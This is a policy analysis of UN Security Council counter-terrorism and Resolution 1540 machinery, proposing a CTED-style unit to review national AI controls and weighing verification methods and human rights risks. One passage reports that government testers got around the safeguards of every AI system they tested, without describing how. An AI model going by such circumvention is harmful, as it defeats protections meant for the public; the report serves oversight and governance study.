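Resolution 1373 of 28 September 2001 outlawed terrorism and its financing, and ordered states to prosecute terrorists and stop them from crossing borders, as Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) summarises. It also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), made up of all fifteen Council members, and called on states to report to it within 90 days.

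Written reports were the obvious way to start, because the Committee had no permanent experts of its own and governments that would not let foreigners inspect their police could still answer written questions. The Committee's advisers replied to each report with questions and asked for another. Every state submitted a first report, but many fell behind as the rounds continued and the questions became more detailed.

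Even a report submitted on time was weak evidence of enforcement. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Framework Document for CTC Visits to States* (2005) explains that visits would let experts check whether they had understood a country's laws correctly. It also warns against approaching countries "in a purely theoretical and distant way".

On 26 March 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1535, which gave the Committee a permanent expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). The 1540 Committee, which the Council created a month later, got no comparable staff.

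### One assessment from start to finish

The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) proposes countries to visit, giving the Committee a preliminary assessment of each and the reasons for going. The Committee then decides which to visit, in principle according to risk. In February 2020 it approved 33 visits at once, but because of the pandemic only two took place over the next sixteen months, according to CTED's *Conducting hybrid assessment visits to some Member States pro tempore* (2021). Hungary's first assessment is easier to follow than most because its government published the report.

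CTED next asks for the government's consent, which it needs in order to visit. It also prepares a detailed desk survey, known as the DIS, of the country's existing measures. The experts use the state's own reports, laws and statistics, and information from other governments and international organisations.

The team usually includes experts from other organisations. The group that spent five days in Togo in March 2026 had experts from Interpol, the UN drugs and crime office and a West African body against money laundering, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to the Republic of Togo* (2026). Teams try to meet the officials who do the day-to-day work and see some of the places where they do it. In Italy, experts visited Rome's main airport and the cruise port at Civitavecchia, and met civil society groups separately.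 The host agrees to the sites beforehand.

Before leaving, the team presents its main findings to the government. The 2005 rules gave the experts 30 days to draft a report, the state 30 days to comment and CTED another 15 to finish it. By 2012 the state had 60 days to comment. Under the 2005 framework, the visited state has to agree to the factual findings. Since 2008 it has also been able to meet the Committee's members before they consider the report. Each step helps the state correct mistakes but also gives it a chance to soften criticism.

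CTED's experts spent three days in Hungary in June 2025 and made 72 recommendations, including that Hungary consider a comprehensive counter-terrorism strategy. Hungary published the report in July 2026, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee’s assessment visit report public* (2026). Few governments publish theirs. According to the Committee's announcement, even UN agencies and aid providers see a report only if the visited state consents. The UN's outline of the process describes a slightly looser rule, under which CTED shares reports with the UN's counter-terrorism agencies unless the state objects.

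CTED agrees on a list of priority needs with the state, the Committee adopts the list, and CTED looks for an agency or donor with a suitable project, since it does not normally train police or fund equipment itself. The state has nine months from receiving the final report to describe what it has done (the 2005 deadline was 90 days), and the Committee may ask for an oral briefing within fifteen months.

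After that, the state returns to the regular cycle of desk surveys, and many years can pass before the next visit. CTED's November 2026 visit to North Macedonia followed up on visits made in 2006 and 2011, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *News Articles* (2026).

### What the visits have achieved

By June 2026 CTED had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 countries, including a few partly virtual visits during the pandemic. About 70 UN members had never been visited. CTED has recently made roughly eight visits a year. The UAE Mission to the UN, which chaired the Committee in 2023, counted 200 visits by that November, eight of them that year. Global Issues' *Intensifying ISIL threat highlights need to step up counter-terrorism measures* (2026) lists seven countries for the year to February 2026. At eight visits a year, visiting all 193 members once would take 24 years.

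CTED is small for this task. The Committee's website long listed about 40 staff, around half of them legal experts, and CTED's budget was roughly $10 million a year in the early 2020s. Both figures predate the deep cuts in the UN's 2026 budget. IISD reports that governments argued over staff reductions and the funding of special political missions, the budget category that includes CTED.

CTED still has firm support in the Council. On 29 December 2025 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2810, extending CTED's mandate to 5 January 2029 without changing its tasks. The only real dispute was over the length of the extension, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The United States wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other fourteen members wanted the usual four years.

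There is much less evidence that the visits change what governments do. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness of its visits and recommendations, but by November 2025 CTED had not released the review outside the Committee, according to Global Observatory's *CTED’s Mandate Renewal* (2025). In that article, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who worked at CTED and later represented Britain on the Committee, credits the visits with getting a country's ministries to talk to each other, but finds it unclear how far states act on the advice. Some reports appear long after the visit, if at all.

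Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 100 civil society organisations, governments and UN representatives for *Beyond Incremental Reform*. Many thought that CTED's human rights recommendations often had little or no effect on governments. Governments resist advice on human rights more than most other advice, so this finding does not show that advice on passport checks also fails. Confidential reports also do little to expose governments that use counter-terrorism laws for repression.

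CTED's own global surveys of Resolution 1373, most recently in 2021, describe laws and institutions region by region. They can show that more countries have a given law, but not whether a visit led to it, because FATF and neighbouring states were also putting pressure on those governments. Accounts by visited states are no better evidence. Belgium's foreign ministry announced that the UN had given the country a positive assessment, though it acknowledged some challenges. States such as Switzerland and the Philippines have voluntarily reported back on what they did, but each chose which recommendations to mention.

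CTED therefore looks more useful for finding problems than for making governments fix them. Finding problems would still help with AI, since many governments do not yet know what adequate controls would look like.

### Why the 1540 experts can do less

The 1540 Committee's Group of Experts had three of its nine posts empty in March 2026, and any one of the Committee's fifteen members can block the Group's proposals by objecting.

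UN Press' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* shows how this worked in 2025. The United States said that Russia had kept experts away from training events and conferences, especially those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. It gave the example of a forum on the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain complained of "unwarranted objections" by some members. China denied a US accusation that it had prevented agreement on the Committee's 2025 work programme because of a dispute over export controls.

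Russia replied that the Committee must keep strictly to its mandate, that control and oversight are not among its functions, and that states should not use the resolution to interfere in each other's affairs. It also objected to "artificially introducing" topics such as digital development. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants the Committee to direct them strictly.

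Russia is right that the Council did not make the experts inspectors, but the Council did ask the Committee to take note of how non-state actors might use scientific advances. The experts can hardly advise on that if they cannot attend meetings about synthetic pathogens.

CTED also works under a committee of the same fifteen states, so membership alone does not explain the difference. Council members agree more about terrorism than about export controls. How they approve travel probably matters too. When the CTC approves dozens of visits in one decision, each member has to weigh an objection against the whole list, whereas a member of the 1540 Committee can object to a single expert's trip to a conference with little consequence.

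A permanent staff also copes better when the Council is deadlocked. In 2026 the Council's members could not agree on chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies, mainly because China and Russia did not accept that the Iran sanctions committee still existed. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the monthly Council presidents filled in but did only the most urgent work. The posts were still empty on 19 August, when the elected members complained publicly of the longest delay in the Council's history, according to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026). Despite the vacancies, CTED visited Togo in March.

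### An AI review unit

No government has proposed a body to review national AI controls under a Council mandate. The most practical version would be a small permanent unit that serves the 1540 Committee but works like the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). It might start with twelve people.

| Specialists | Posts | What they would review |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators | 2 | Whether the regulator can judge developers' tests |
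| Security engineers | 2 | Rules for protecting model weights |
| Biologists and a chemist | 4 | DNA screening, biological design tools and controls on toxin-design software |
| Lawyers | 2 | Criminal laws, licences and rights of appeal |
| Export control specialist | 1 | Electronic transfers of covered models |
| Coordinator | 1 | Visits and requests for assistance |

A visit would mainly review the government, because the Council's duties would bind states rather than companies. The team would visit developers, DNA suppliers and university laboratories, as CTED visits airports, to see whether the government's rules work in practice. At a developer, for example, it could ask who is allowed to copy the model weights and whether the regulator has ever checked, but it would not test the models itself.

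The unit would need to choose its visits carefully. If it managed six a year, it could use two or three to see each of the roughly five countries with frontier developers every two years. The other three or four could go to countries with DNA suppliers, large cloud hosts or specialised biology laboratories. Other countries would get a yearly desk survey, with a visit if something changed. A fifteen-year gap between visits, like North Macedonia's, would make a review of AI controls useless.

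The United States and China would be the most important states to visit, and either could decline. The resolution could at least make refusals public by requiring the Secretary-General to publish each year which states the unit had asked to visit and which had agreed. This requirement would have to be in the resolution itself, because if the Council left publication to the Committee, one member could block it.

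### Keeping secrets from the Committee

CTED's visiting experts may share confidential material only with the Committee, CTED and others taking part in the assessment. For AI, that is still too many people, because the Committee consists of fifteen governments, some of them rivals, and five of its members change every year. An American developer would not want Chinese and Russian diplomats to see a description of its security, and a Chinese developer would have the same worry about American diplomats.

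The most sensitive material should therefore stay with the developer or regulator that holds it. Experts could read security plans and dangerous test results on site, take no copies and record only their conclusion. They would report to the Committee, for instance, that the national rules on securing model weights were adequate, inadequate or impossible to judge. A short public version would cover facts that don't need to be secret, such as whether the country has a regulator, how many specialists it employs and whether it requires DNA screening. The unit could withhold details of a weakness until the government had had time to fix it.

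Under this arrangement the Committee would have to trust the experts' judgement without seeing all their evidence. Members would accept that only if they believed the experts were competent and did not favour any government.

### Guiding principles as a method

After a meeting in India in October 2022, the CTC's members agreed to prepare three sets of non-binding principles on new technologies, with CTED's help. They issued the set on drones in December 2023 and the set on new financial technologies in January 2025. By the end of November 2025, they had not begun the third set, on information and communication technologies, the subject closest to AI.

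Dividing the subject was sensible because the Committee could finish the drone principles without settling arguments about the internet. An AI unit could also divide its work, starting with DNA screening, where good practice is clearest, and then covering model-weight security and testing. Its principles could show a ministry what "appropriate effective" controls look like without turning every technical detail into a legal duty.

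Even the fastest set took fourteen months, and at that pace advice on AI could be partly out of date when it appeared. The unit should be able to publish technical guidance under its own name within a few months, marked as the experts' view, and let the Committee endorse it later. It should then revise the guidance every year, whereas the CTC's 2015 Madrid Guiding Principles, on foreign terrorist fighters, got an addendum only after three years.

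### Recruiting specialists

The UN cannot match frontier developers' salaries, but the unit needs only four AI and security specialists, and some people would accept lower pay for a few years of unusual access and public service. Lawyers and biologists should be easier to find. It may be harder to fund the posts while the UN is cutting staff, and then to get fifteen governments to agree on who fills them, than to find candidates.

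The unit would benefit from borrowing experts for individual visits, as CTED does from Interpol and other organisations. The obvious sources are government institutes that already test AI models, including Britain's. But a team borrowed mostly from Britain and the United States would confirm Russia's suspicion that Western states want to decide which AI uses are acceptable. The unit would need a roster that included Chinese, Indian, African and Latin American specialists, and nobody should review their own country or a recent employer. These rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people, which is a real drawback in such a small field.

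Voluntary donations could pay for more staff, but they can also skew a body's priorities. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which is separate from CTED, has received more than $400 million in donations since 2017. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues report complaints that it favours short projects that donors will fund over its job of coordinating the UN's work. Donations are suitable for training and equipment, but the reviewers' salaries should come from the UN's regular budget so that no government can buy more visits to its rivals.

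### Staying independent

Formal powers do not guarantee independence. The Council's ombudsperson reviews people's requests to be removed from its sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaida. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee overrides it, which is more power than a reviewer under an AI mandate is likely to get. Yet Richard Malanjum resigned as ombudsperson in March 2025 over the post's lack of independence. He had complained that he worked on a consultant's contract, did not control his staff or budget, and faced attempts by governments to influence his cases.

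An AI unit would need protection against the same problems from the start. The Secretary-General should appoint its experts as UN staff for fixed terms, without the Committee's approval. The Committee could approve a yearly list of visits but not veto individual trips. It could attach comments to a report but not edit the findings. A five-year mandate would give members fewer chances to threaten to close the unit.

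Russia would probably oppose all of this, given its position on the 1540 experts, and the United States has its own objections to international oversight of AI. If sponsors had to bargain, they should give up some control over appointments before the experts' right to write their own findings. A unit whose reports any member could rewrite would do some harm, because a government could cite a clean report as proof that its weak controls were sound.

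The Council could probably get a small group of competent experts now, but not an independent one. Governments that volunteer could still test the method. Belgium used its last term on the Council to argue that every UN member should take part in assessments like CTED's, according to *UN gives positive assessment of Belgium's progress in preventing and combating terrorism*, published by Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs. A few such governments could invite a team to review their AI controls and publish the results, as Hungary did. Volunteers tend to be countries with little to hide, so their reports would be more useful for judging whether the method works than for finding the worst gaps.

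## Checking compliance without a verification system

A government can comply with an AI mandate on paper without changing anything in practice, so anyone judging the mandate would need to know whether a state has passed the required law, whether officials enforce it, and whether enforcement makes an attack less likely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares AI rules to a tax system, in which a government writes the tax code, deducts tax from wages and audits people afterwards. But an AI rule can be enforced well and still do little to stop attackers, just as a well-enforced tax can raise little money.

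### Law, enforcement and danger

Reports under Resolution 1540 mostly describe laws. The UN 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that a state can report before all its measures are in place. Much of the information is also old. Smith and colleagues note that by the 2022 review only 124 states had added anything to their first report. A report from 2005 can show that a country had an export control law, but not whether its licensing office is still staffed.

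Stanford University's security research centre, CISAC, recommended in *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007) letting the Committee request information country by country, in light of everything it knew from other sources. For AI, the experts could then ask a particular government how many developers its regulator had examined that year. The Committee can already ask for more information, but states need not answer. In a March 2026 statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government called for stronger enforcement provisions and a fully staffed Group of Experts. Even a fully staffed group would depend largely on what governments chose to tell it. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI tools could help governments find contradictions in their own reports, but a consistent report can still be wrong.

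A good record of enforcement would not prove that the rules reduce the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if outsiders could confirm that a model scored below a set level on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the test measures the right thing.

Attacks are too rare to settle the matter. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with AI help is 2 per cent without the mandate and 1 per cent with it. The chance of ten years without an attack is then

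0.98^10 ≈ 82 per cent without the mandate, and 0.99^10 ≈ 90 per cent with it.

Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that the mandate works, because that outcome would be almost as likely if the mandate had achieved nothing. Governments would have to measure whether preventive measures work, such as whether DNA suppliers refuse suspicious test orders and whether an AI model's safeguards hold up when experts try to break them.

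### What weapons inspectors can do

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and can refer a state to the Security Council, but it cannot impose penalties itself. The chemical weapons agency, the OPCW, makes routine inspections and can also carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member accuses another. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no formal process for checking its members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, in 2002, but IAEA inspectors could then inspect it, whereas the biological convention gave nobody the right to enter the Soviet laboratories.

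An AI mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 would be closest to the biological convention. The subject is also similar. NTI explains that biological research is hard to verify when it is spread throughout the economy and the same work can be peaceful or malicious. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is digital, harder to detect and largely developed outside governments. Hatz replies that learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI is useful in itself.

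Some researchers still want inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes challenge inspections copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such inspections would require states to accept far more intrusion than they did under Resolution 1540 in 2004.

### What outsiders could observe

Laws and licences are the easiest to check, because most governments publish their statutes and some publish registers of licences. Registers also provide weak evidence about enforcement, since a regulator that has approved every application for five years may be careless or may have had only careful applicants.

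Audits of developers reveal more. An auditor compares what a company says it does with its records, its computer systems and what its staff say. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspections possible with today's methods, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes monitoring designed to catch active deception and is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Audits can therefore find missing tests and sloppy security more reliably than deliberate fraud. Carelessness is probably more common than fraud among ordinary companies, which makes this limitation less serious.

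Government institutes can also test AI models, which gives the most direct evidence of how dangerous they are. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer ones took its experts much longer. A test in which a model gives dangerous help is stronger evidence than one in which it doesn't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the 2024 tests, so a mandate would have to make access compulsory to reach a developer that refused.

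Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on hardware, since chips are easier to count than software. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the access they need. Five, such as satellite images and customs data, need little or no permission from the country concerned. Three are inspections, and two rely on chips that report their own location or use. They are meant to detect data centres and training runs that exceed an agreed limit. An AI mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 would not limit data centres or training runs, so these methods would mainly help to find developers that a regulator had overlooked or chosen not to report.

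According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, they look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It is easier to trace who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company but located the facilities housing only 15 per cent of them, partly because it looked only for large sites.

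A limit of 10 megawatts is adequate for the biggest general models but not for biological ones. At typical efficiency an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

In the same time, a hundred chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the threshold suggested for biological models. A site that small has no outward feature that would identify it to a satellite.

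Finding a data centre also doesn't show what people are doing in it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a new way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. This is less invasive than a visit, but it reveals only the location. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence about use: whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence, security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. They expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and devices until research advances substantially. The proposals are also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

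Insiders are the most practical source of evidence on compliance for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready in less than a year. An employee may know that the regulator has never visited their workplace, which satellite images could not show. But speaking up is dangerous in some countries, so the paper suggests guaranteeing asylum to those who do.

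Incident reports are harder to interpret. A country may have none because its developers are careful or because they never look for incidents. Comparing reports across countries helps a little, because large companies often have to report in several places. If a company reported a theft of model weights to the European Commission and its home regulator had no record of it, the regulator would need to explain why.

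### Open-weight and small models

Most of these checks depend on the developer still controlling its model. Publishing the weights makes testing easier, because an evaluator no longer needs the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models. But nobody can count the copies of such a model, see how people use them or test every modified version. China would also have little reason to accept an American agency's verdict on a Chinese company.

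A regulator can't detect small biological models by their hardware, so it is more likely to find their developers through grant records and scientific papers than through satellite images. Assessing the models takes biologists as well as AI specialists.

| Check | Large model that stays with its developer | Published open-weight model | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and licences | Show the duty, not its enforcement | Same | Same, if the law covers such models |
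| Audit | Works for carelessness, less well for fraud | Covers the decision to publish, not later copies | Works once the regulator has found the developer |
| Independent evaluation | Needs the developer's cooperation | Needs no permission, but misses modified versions | Possible, but few institutes have the expertise |
| Data centres and chips | Can reveal large training sites | Fails for copies and small modifications | Fails |
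| Incident reports | Depend on what the developer sees and admits | Fail for most use, which nobody monitors | Fail when users run the model themselves |

### A regulator that never visits

Suppose a country copies the AI duties the Council imposes into national law, names a regulator and reports full compliance. The country's only notable AI developer makes a protein-design tool. The regulator has five staff and in three years has never asked to see the company's test results.

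The 1540 experts would read the law, find a clause for each duty and enter an "X" in the matrix. They would have little reason for suspicion, because every law in the report exists. The company's employees would know that no inspector had come, but they might prefer that. An independent national audit office, if the country has one, could discover the lack of inspections by asking how the regulator spent its budget. A visiting team like CTED's could discover it on the first morning by asking for an inspection file, but only if the government had invited the team.

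If a foreign institute discovered that the company's tool can help design a dangerous toxin, this would suggest that the regulator had missed something, but not that it had never looked. Whether it had looked would most likely come out through a former employee, or through reporters asking questions after an accident or a theft.

If a newspaper published the story, the experts could draft a letter asking for the regulator's inspection records, and send it if none of the Committee's fifteen members objected. They could propose changing the "X" to a "?", but the state would comment first and could refuse to let the Committee publish the result. The Committee could help arrange training, which might be all a five-person regulator needs. Other governments could raise the case at a Council briefing, but none of these steps would oblige the regulator to visit the company.

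Paragraph 3 of the model AI text should require states to "take and enforce" effective measures, as paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 does, rather than only to "take" them. A state that never enforced its controls would then be in breach. The paragraph should also require each government to publish every year how many developers it examined, how many releases it delayed or refused, and what penalties it imposed. A government could lie, but a false number is easier to expose than a vague claim of compliance, and a truthful report of zero would at least prompt questions.

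### What the Council could enforce

The 1540 Committee relies on dialogue and assistance. It is not a sanctions committee, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. According to Security Council Report, it took part in 26 outreach events in 2025. This approach suits governments that want to comply but lack staff, but it does little about a government that has decided not to interfere with its AI developer.

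Under Article 41 the Council could go further, for example by freezing officials' assets or banning sales of AI chips to the country. It has never imposed sanctions on a state for failing to carry out Resolution 1540. It sanctioned Iran from 2006, but by then IAEA inspectors had found violations and the agency had reported the case. Without inspectors, Council members would have to rely on press reports, a foreign institute's tests or intelligence. Many governments would be especially wary of intelligence because the United States presented the Council with false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

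A permanent member can also veto sanctions against itself, because Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI but not under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions. The United States and China can therefore block Council sanctions against themselves and any ally they choose to protect.

Permanent members can veto penalties even when the evidence is good. In 2016 a joint mission of the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia blocked the renewal of the mission later that year. In 2021 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. If the Council wouldn't punish a government for using chemical weapons, it is very unlikely to punish a permanent member's ally for regulating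 AI poorly.

The Council can at least discuss such cases in public, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 China and Russia voted against a meeting under the agenda item that covers Iran's nuclear programme, but lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Public criticism could matter to a country that wants to sell its AI models abroad, even if it is a weaker threat than a formal public listing.

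### Whether unverified duties are worth having

The best argument for unverified duties is that laws are useful even when nobody from abroad checks them. Laws give prosecutors an offence to charge and companies a common standard, which many will follow without an inspection. Honest officials can cite an international duty when they ask for a budget. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, yet 189 states have joined it and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

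The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for years in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, while remaining a member in good standing and one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Voluntary declarations have not made up for the lack of inspections. Smith and colleagues report that only 60 of the 189 members have filed one every year since 2020, and 35 had never filed one by mid-2025.

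False assurance does the most harm when governments rely on it. Under Resolution 1540, they probably relax few of their own controls because another country has an "X" in its matrix. They would rely on each other more under an AI mandate, since most states would depend on other countries' test results. In the invented case, dozens of governments might allow the protein-design tool into their countries because its home state had reported full compliance.

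The criminal prohibitions are worth having even without verification, because states do not relax their defences when a neighbour outlaws nerve agents. But governments should not rely on other states to test AI models and secure the weights without evidence that those duties are enforced. They should ask to see the test results and find out who checked them.

The Committee could record a country's laws and its enforcement of them separately, and leave the enforcement entry blank if nobody outside the government had checked it. For the Biological Weapons Convention, NTI proposes a process modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts assess a country's readiness for health emergencies at the country's request. A government that wanted its blank entry filled could ask for a similar review of its AI regulator.

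## Human rights damage from broadly worded Council mandates

A government can also cite a Council mandate to justify a law so broad that prosecutors use it against journalists, opposition politicians or charities. Reviewers who look for missing laws and idle regulators can easily approve such a law. Governments have passed many of these laws since the Council ordered them to criminalise terrorism in 2001. An AI mandate could encourage more, although its subject is narrower and the damage would probably be smaller.

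### A crime the Council did not define

Paragraph 2(e) of Resolution 1373 ordered states to make terrorist acts "serious criminal offences in domestic laws and regulations" (quoted in Castillo 2026, *Defining terrorism*, a guide for legislators). The Council did not define a terrorist act. Before this order, most states prosecuted political violence as ordinary crime or as an offence against public order, and they began to create terrorism offences only afterwards, according to Saul (2021) in *Defining Terrorism in International Law*.

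Each government wrote its own definition of terrorism. In 2011 the UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon cited 37 national laws as evidence of a shared view. Saul disagreed, pointing out that Egypt's law covered public disorder, Uzbekistan's harm to international relations and Saudi Arabia's violations of honour.

Resolution 1373 also required states to punish people who finance, plan, prepare or support terrorism, so a vague definition of terrorism makes each of these offences vague too. If a law counts disturbing public order as terrorism, someone who pays the rent on a protest group's office may be financing terrorists. Criminal law should let people know in advance what is illegal, and many of these laws do not. Vague definitions also hinder the fight against terrorism, because many countries extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime both there and in the country making the request.

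The Council described terrorism more carefully in Resolution 1566, in October 2004. An act had to be intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, be meant to terrorise people or coerce a government, and be an offence under an existing counter-terrorism treaty. Every UN member had already sent the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) a first report before the resolution was adopted. The Council did not require states to bring their laws into line with this description, and Saul finds that it had little influence.

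The CTC gave governments little reason to keep their laws narrow. Its first chair, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said in January 2002 that assessing respect for human rights was "outside the scope" of its mandate, according to FindLaw's *The UN Security Council's Slowly Improving Message on Counterterrorism and Human Rights*. A few months later he told the Security Council that the CTC would be more direct about gaps in states' measures and ask how they would fill them. It would "remain aware" of human rights concerns, partly through contact with the UN's human rights office. That autumn he cited new laws around the world as a sign of progress, as UN News reported in *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee key tool in fighting menace, Chairman says*.

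According to Human Rights Watch, Greenstock also pointed out that the CTC never asked states to do anything incompatible with their human rights obligations. This was a fair defence of the CTC's intentions. But a government without a terrorism law could expect questions from a Security Council committee, while one whose law was too broad could expect them only from much less powerful UN bodies.

### Three national laws

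In 2008 India's Parliament added a reference to the Council's Resolution 1373 to the preamble of the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act. Under the act, conduct can be terrorist if it is merely *likely* to threaten India's unity or security, and the listed harms include disrupting essential supplies. In October 2020 police arrested Siddique Kappan, a journalist on his way to report on the alleged gang rape and killing of a young woman, and charged him under the act. He spent more than two years in jail without a conviction. The government told Parliament that police had arrested 5,922 people under the act from 2016 to 2019 and that courts had convicted 132. Indian trials are slow, so some of the others may have been guilty, but the act makes bail so hard to get that people can spend years in jail without being convicted.

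Saudi Arabia's 2014 terrorism law covered acts intended to disturb public order or insult the reputation of the state. Five months after it took effect, a court used it to sentence Waleed Abu al-Khair, a lawyer who had defended dissidents, to fifteen years in prison. A new law in 2017 dropped the words about reputation but kept those about public order.

The closest parallel to an AI mandate is a law that Turkey's parliament passed in December 2020. Its title referred to weapons of mass destruction, and its stated purpose was to carry out Council sanctions against their financing, but only a handful of its 43 articles dealt with that. Others let the interior minister suspend officials of associations, including charities and human rights groups, who were facing prosecution for terrorism-related offences. This power was very wide because Turkish prosecutors had brought such charges against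 thousands of government critics.

### What the UN's own experts found

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor, was the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism from 2017 to 2023, an independent expert role that reports to the Human Rights Council. Her 2018 report analysed how the Security Council makes counter-terrorism rules, and she summarised it in Just Security's *The U.N. Security Council’s Outsized Role in Shaping Counter Terrorism Regulation*. She found that the Council drafted rules quickly, consulted almost no one outside the Council and set no standard for judging whether states violated rights when they carried out the rules. She also criticised it for using "terrorist act" in Resolution 2178 without defining the term. The report is a legal analysis, so it is good evidence of how abuse becomes possible but weak evidence of how often it happens.

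Ní Aoláin's later work tried to fill that gap. According to her 2019 report, 68 per cent of the relevant complaints that her office sent to governments in 2017 and 2018 concerned measures against civil society. Her global study, *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* (2023), drew on 13 regional consultations, two surveys, 110 written submissions (78 of them from civil society) and a review of complaints by other UN experts. It reports that about 62 per cent of the complaints reviewed concerned judicial harassment, such as baseless prosecutions. Of the submissions, 35 per cent alleged arbitrary detention, 27 per cent torture or ill-treatment and 16 per cent extrajudicial killings.

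These percentages cannot show how common abuse is worldwide, because people who had suffered it had the most reason to contribute. The study also had no comparison group of countries without such laws. But similar complaints came from every region, so the reported abuse is hard to dismiss as the work of a few bad governments.

Recent work reaches similar conclusions. Ben Saul, the scholar who compared the national definitions, became Special Rapporteur in November 2023. In June 2026 he said that the older kinds of abuse "continue unabated" and that governments now also use AI to invade people's privacy (Baroni, 2026, *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*). Castillo calls vague definitions one of the most common sources of rights violations in counter-terrorism. *Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights* (Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies,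 2026) makes a similar point. These are not three independent findings, however, because Saul advised on Castillo's guide and the institute was responding to Saul's report.

### Resolution 2396, an earlier mandate on technology

The Council adopted the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)* on 21 December 2017, when Islamic State was losing its territory and its foreign fighters were moving on. It is the closest precedent for an AI mandate, because the Council ordered every state to build particular technical systems. Each of these paragraphs uses the binding verb "decides":

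- under paragraph 11, states must make airlines hand over advance passenger information, which is mainly the identity and passport details of people on a flight;
- under paragraph 12, states must become able to collect and analyse passenger name records, the booking files that can include contact details, payment methods and travel companions;
- under paragraph 13, they must develop watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists;
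- under paragraph 15, they must develop systems to collect biometric data, which could include fingerprints and facial recognition.

The vote was unanimous. The American delegate told the Council that all countries, "not just a few", would now develop these abilities, and that the United States had used them in ways that respected privacy, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8148th meeting* (2017). Egypt complained that paragraphs 12 and 15 created costly obligations for poor states. It had tried to make those obligations depend on funding, but the final text only encouraged assistance.

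All four paragraphs mention human rights or international obligations, but none explains what those require. The Council set no limit on how long governments may keep the data and required no independent oversight. It gave people no way to find out whether they are on a watch list or to get off it. Paragraph 15 does not specify whose biometrics to collect, and a government that wants to recognise a suspect at an airport will have to scan everyone.

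Resolution 1373 (2001) did not define terrorism, which also affects the watch lists of suspected terrorists that Resolution 2396 (2017) requires. Each state decides under its own law who counts as a suspected terrorist, so a journalist charged under a broad law can end up on a list. The Council encourages states to share these lists, so the journalist may then have trouble at another country's border.

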